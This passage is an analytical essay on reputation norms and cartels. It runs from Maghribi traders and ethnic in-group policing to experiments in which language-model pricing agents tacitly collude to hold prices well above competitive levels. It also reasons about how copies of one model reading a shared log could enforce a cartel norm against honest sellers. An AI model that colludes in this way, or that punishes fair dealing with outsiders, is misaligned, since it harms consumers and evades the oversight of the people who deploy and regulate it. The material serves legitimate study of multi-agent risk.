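Suppose that when one member helps another, for example by passing on work, the recipient gains b = 5 and the helper loses c = 1. A member that offers an outsider a fair price might gain 2 by winning a sale from an overpriced rival. But if all members see one another's standing, it would then lose help worth about 5, so it keeps its price high. Other members are willing to refuse it help because refusing saves them 1 and leaves their standing intact. Under stern judging, any member that kept helping the fair-priced seller would also fall into bad standing.

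### Merchants and ethnic groups

Merchants may have used a similar norm in the eleventh century. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, studied the Maghribi traders, who sent goods around the Mediterranean and relied on agents overseas to handle them. In Greif's account, they formed a coalition whose members hired only one another as agents and never hired anyone who had cheated a member. If a known cheater traded as a merchant, members could cheat him without counting as cheaters themselves, much as under a standing norm.

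Merchants also had a selfish reason to avoid a known cheater. He could expect little work from other members, so he had less to lose by cheating again, and an employer would have had to pay him more to keep him honest. An agent who cheated an outsider did not break these rules, which protected only members.

Historians disagree about whether the coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* that the Maghribis used formal legal mechanisms and went into business with outsiders, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition operating. Greif replied the same year in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, defending the reputation account with quantitative and documentary evidence. The case is therefore more useful as an illustration of how a closed group could enforce its rules than as proof that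 one did.

A group can also use its power over members to protect outsiders. In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin described two ways ethnic groups can keep the peace with each other. In the first, people avoid starting disputes with members of the other group because they expect any dispute to spread to both groups. In the second, which they called in-group policing, people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect that group to find and punish the offender itself.

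In-group policing requires detailed information only inside each group, where people know one another and meet often. Suppose an agent has nine in ten of its dealings within its own group, and each round of mutual cooperation is worth 1 point. If the group excludes it for ten rounds, it loses about 9 points. That threat could deter it from cheating outsiders or, under the cartel's norm, from treating them fairly. A group has more reason to enforce fair treatment if outsiders can respond to cheating by refusing to deal with any of its members.

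Wolitzky reviews evidence that sanctions work better within ethnic groups than across them. In western Kenya, Miguel and Gugerty found that school committees in ethnically diverse areas put less pressure on parents who were behind with their fees, and that schools there had less funding. In an experiment in Kampala, people gave substantially more to their own ethnic group than to others when the recipient could see who was giving, but were equally generous to both when the recipient could not. This suggests that they feared punishment from their own group, rather than simply liking its members more.

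### Collusion among a few sellers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and treats markets as the central case. Collusion can arise without developers intending it, because agents may learn that it is profitable. It is explicit if the agents communicate about it and tacit if each responds only to what the others do. As Lee points out, antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it is unclear whether the law covers tacit collusion between agents. Reid and colleagues add that the organisation deploying a colluding agent typically benefits while consumers pay. The organisation therefore has little financial reason to intervene.

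Some of the evidence comes from simpler pricing software that German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study by Assad and colleagues, in which adoption raised margins by 9% in markets with more than one station and by 28% in markets with exactly two. Reid and colleagues put the increase at roughly 36% in markets with two or three stations. According to Lee, margins in two-station markets rose when both stations adopted the software but not when only one did. This suggests that the stations competed less with each other, since software that merely set better prices should have helped a single adopter too.

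Language-model agents can also keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues placed two to five patient sellers, all running on the same DeepSeek-R1 model, in a simulated market for up to 1,000 periods. They repeated each condition ten times. The agents saw one another's past prices but could not exchange messages.

Keppo and colleagues report prices 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. All four figures use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, as the baseline, although the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table gives mark-ups recalculated from the paper's demand formula. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit.

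| Sellers | Competitive price | Average price charged | Monopoly price | Mark-up over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, but less than the published percentages suggest. With five sellers, prices had not settled after 1,000 periods, and the 1.51 figure is an average of the lowest price in the last period.

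When one of two sellers could not see the other's past prices, the mark-up fell from 22% to 7%, because a seller cannot respond to a price cut it cannot detect.

Some high prices do not depend on a threat of punishment. In Lee's market of four sellers, each earns about 0.08 per period at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price earns 0.34. The threat of competing forever afterward would deter this cut only if δ were at least about 0.54. But in mixed markets that had settled, agents running on Gemini responded to a new price cut only about one time in five. They had led prices upward but earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that charged slightly less.

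*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar distinction among simulated traders that use reinforcement learning. The traders sustained collusive profits without agreement, communication or intent. In some markets, they did so through strategies in which certain price movements trigger punishment. In others, Dou and colleagues traced the profits to a learning bias that makes the algorithms discard some strategies too readily. High profits alone therefore do not show that agents are enforcing a norm.

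Communication and outside enforcement can change how much agents collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which language-model firms divided up markets without direct communication. According to Lee's summary of the new results, telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

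The pricing agents in these experiments faced the same few rivals in every period, so each could respond directly to a rival's price cut. None of the experiments tested whether an agent would punish a stranger for treating someone else fairly. A large coalition whose members rarely met would have to rely on that kind of punishment.

### What a large coalition would need

Sugaya and Wolitzky's result about committed defectors implies that a small share of faulty agents can ruin honest trade among anonymous agents. The same result applies to a coalition that exploits outsiders, where the committed defectors are agents that always deal honestly. If the coalition's members are anonymous, a small share of these honest agents can protect outsiders.

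A coalition could avoid this problem by giving members lasting names, as the Maghribi traders had, and denying help to agents that don't join in. But it may be unable to stop those agents from selling to outsiders. High prices are like a public good for sellers, since a seller that undercuts the others still benefits from their high prices. In Lee's market, if one of the four sellers always charges 1.50 and the others stay at the monopoly price, the other three earn about 0.08 each, no more than under competition. Such a cartel therefore needs nearly every seller that could serve its customers to take part. A coalition that cheats outsiders one at a time is less vulnerable, because an honest seller takes away only the customers that find it.

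The coalition also has to learn which members have dealt fairly with outsiders so that it can punish them. Often only the outsider saw the deal, and it has no reason to tell the coalition. But the outsider might post a favorable public review, which would help honest sellers find customers and also identify them to the coalition.

If the coalition's list is public, outsiders can use it too. A customer who understands the norm will see that some of the "bad" members are honest sellers, and can buy from them. In the example with b = 5 and c = 1, a member that dealt fairly gained 2 but lost help worth 5. If its bad mark also brought it extra business worth more than 3, it would do better by dealing fairly.

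A larger coalition is less likely to keep the list among its members. Suppose each member independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of showing it to an outsider. The chance that nobody does is 99.99% for a coalition of ten, but only about 0.005% for a coalition of a million.

Members must also agree that fair dealing with outsiders is bad. Suppose a share s of them use the coalition's version of simple standing, the rest use the ordinary version, and each helps only those it considers good. If a member refuses to help a seller that has dealt fairly with an outsider, it saves 1 but loses 5(1 − s), because those who use the ordinary version will then consider the member bad. Those who use the coalition's version will consider the member good either way. The member is therefore better off refusing only if s is above 80%.

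The coalition needs much less agreement under stern judging. Users of its version would condemn the member for helping, so helping would lower the member's payoff by 1 + 5s. Refusing would still lower it by 5(1 − s), so the member would do better to refuse once s exceeded 40%. A strict norm therefore makes it easier for a minority to impose its rule on others, provided reputations are public.

### When the members are copies

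Agents that run on one model might meet these conditions without trying to organise. If the model had learned a norm that favors sellers over outsiders, every copy could apply it from the start. If the copies also read the same public log, they could reach the same verdict on each member without exchanging messages. In the example, a model used by more than 40% of agents could then be enough under stern judging.

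The evidence that sharing a model leads to collusion is mixed. In Lee's single-model markets, the sellers' gains depended on the model. GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above the monopoly level without settling, and two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep any market from settling. Lee also reports that in *Institutional AI*'s experiments, pairs on the same model did not collude more strongly than mixed pairs. The experiments on how models judge a refusal did not distinguish members from outsiders, so they do not show whether any current model would condemn fair dealing with an outsider.

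If a shared model advises buyers as well as sellers, a high price moves money from some of its users to others and prevents some sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. A provider that wanted to maximise its users' total payoff would have less reason to support the cartel than one whose model advised only sellers. Buyers' agents running on the same model could also read the public log and work out which sellers the coalition would punish.

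Newcomers could help enforce the norm without understanding it. Reid and colleagues warn that colluding agents might shape the reputation records and norms that new agents start from, although nobody has yet observed this at scale. A newcomer that sees only a bad rating may assume that an honest seller cheated someone and refuse to deal with it. If the record also described the deal behind the rating, the newcomer could see that the seller's only offence was charging an outsider a fair price.
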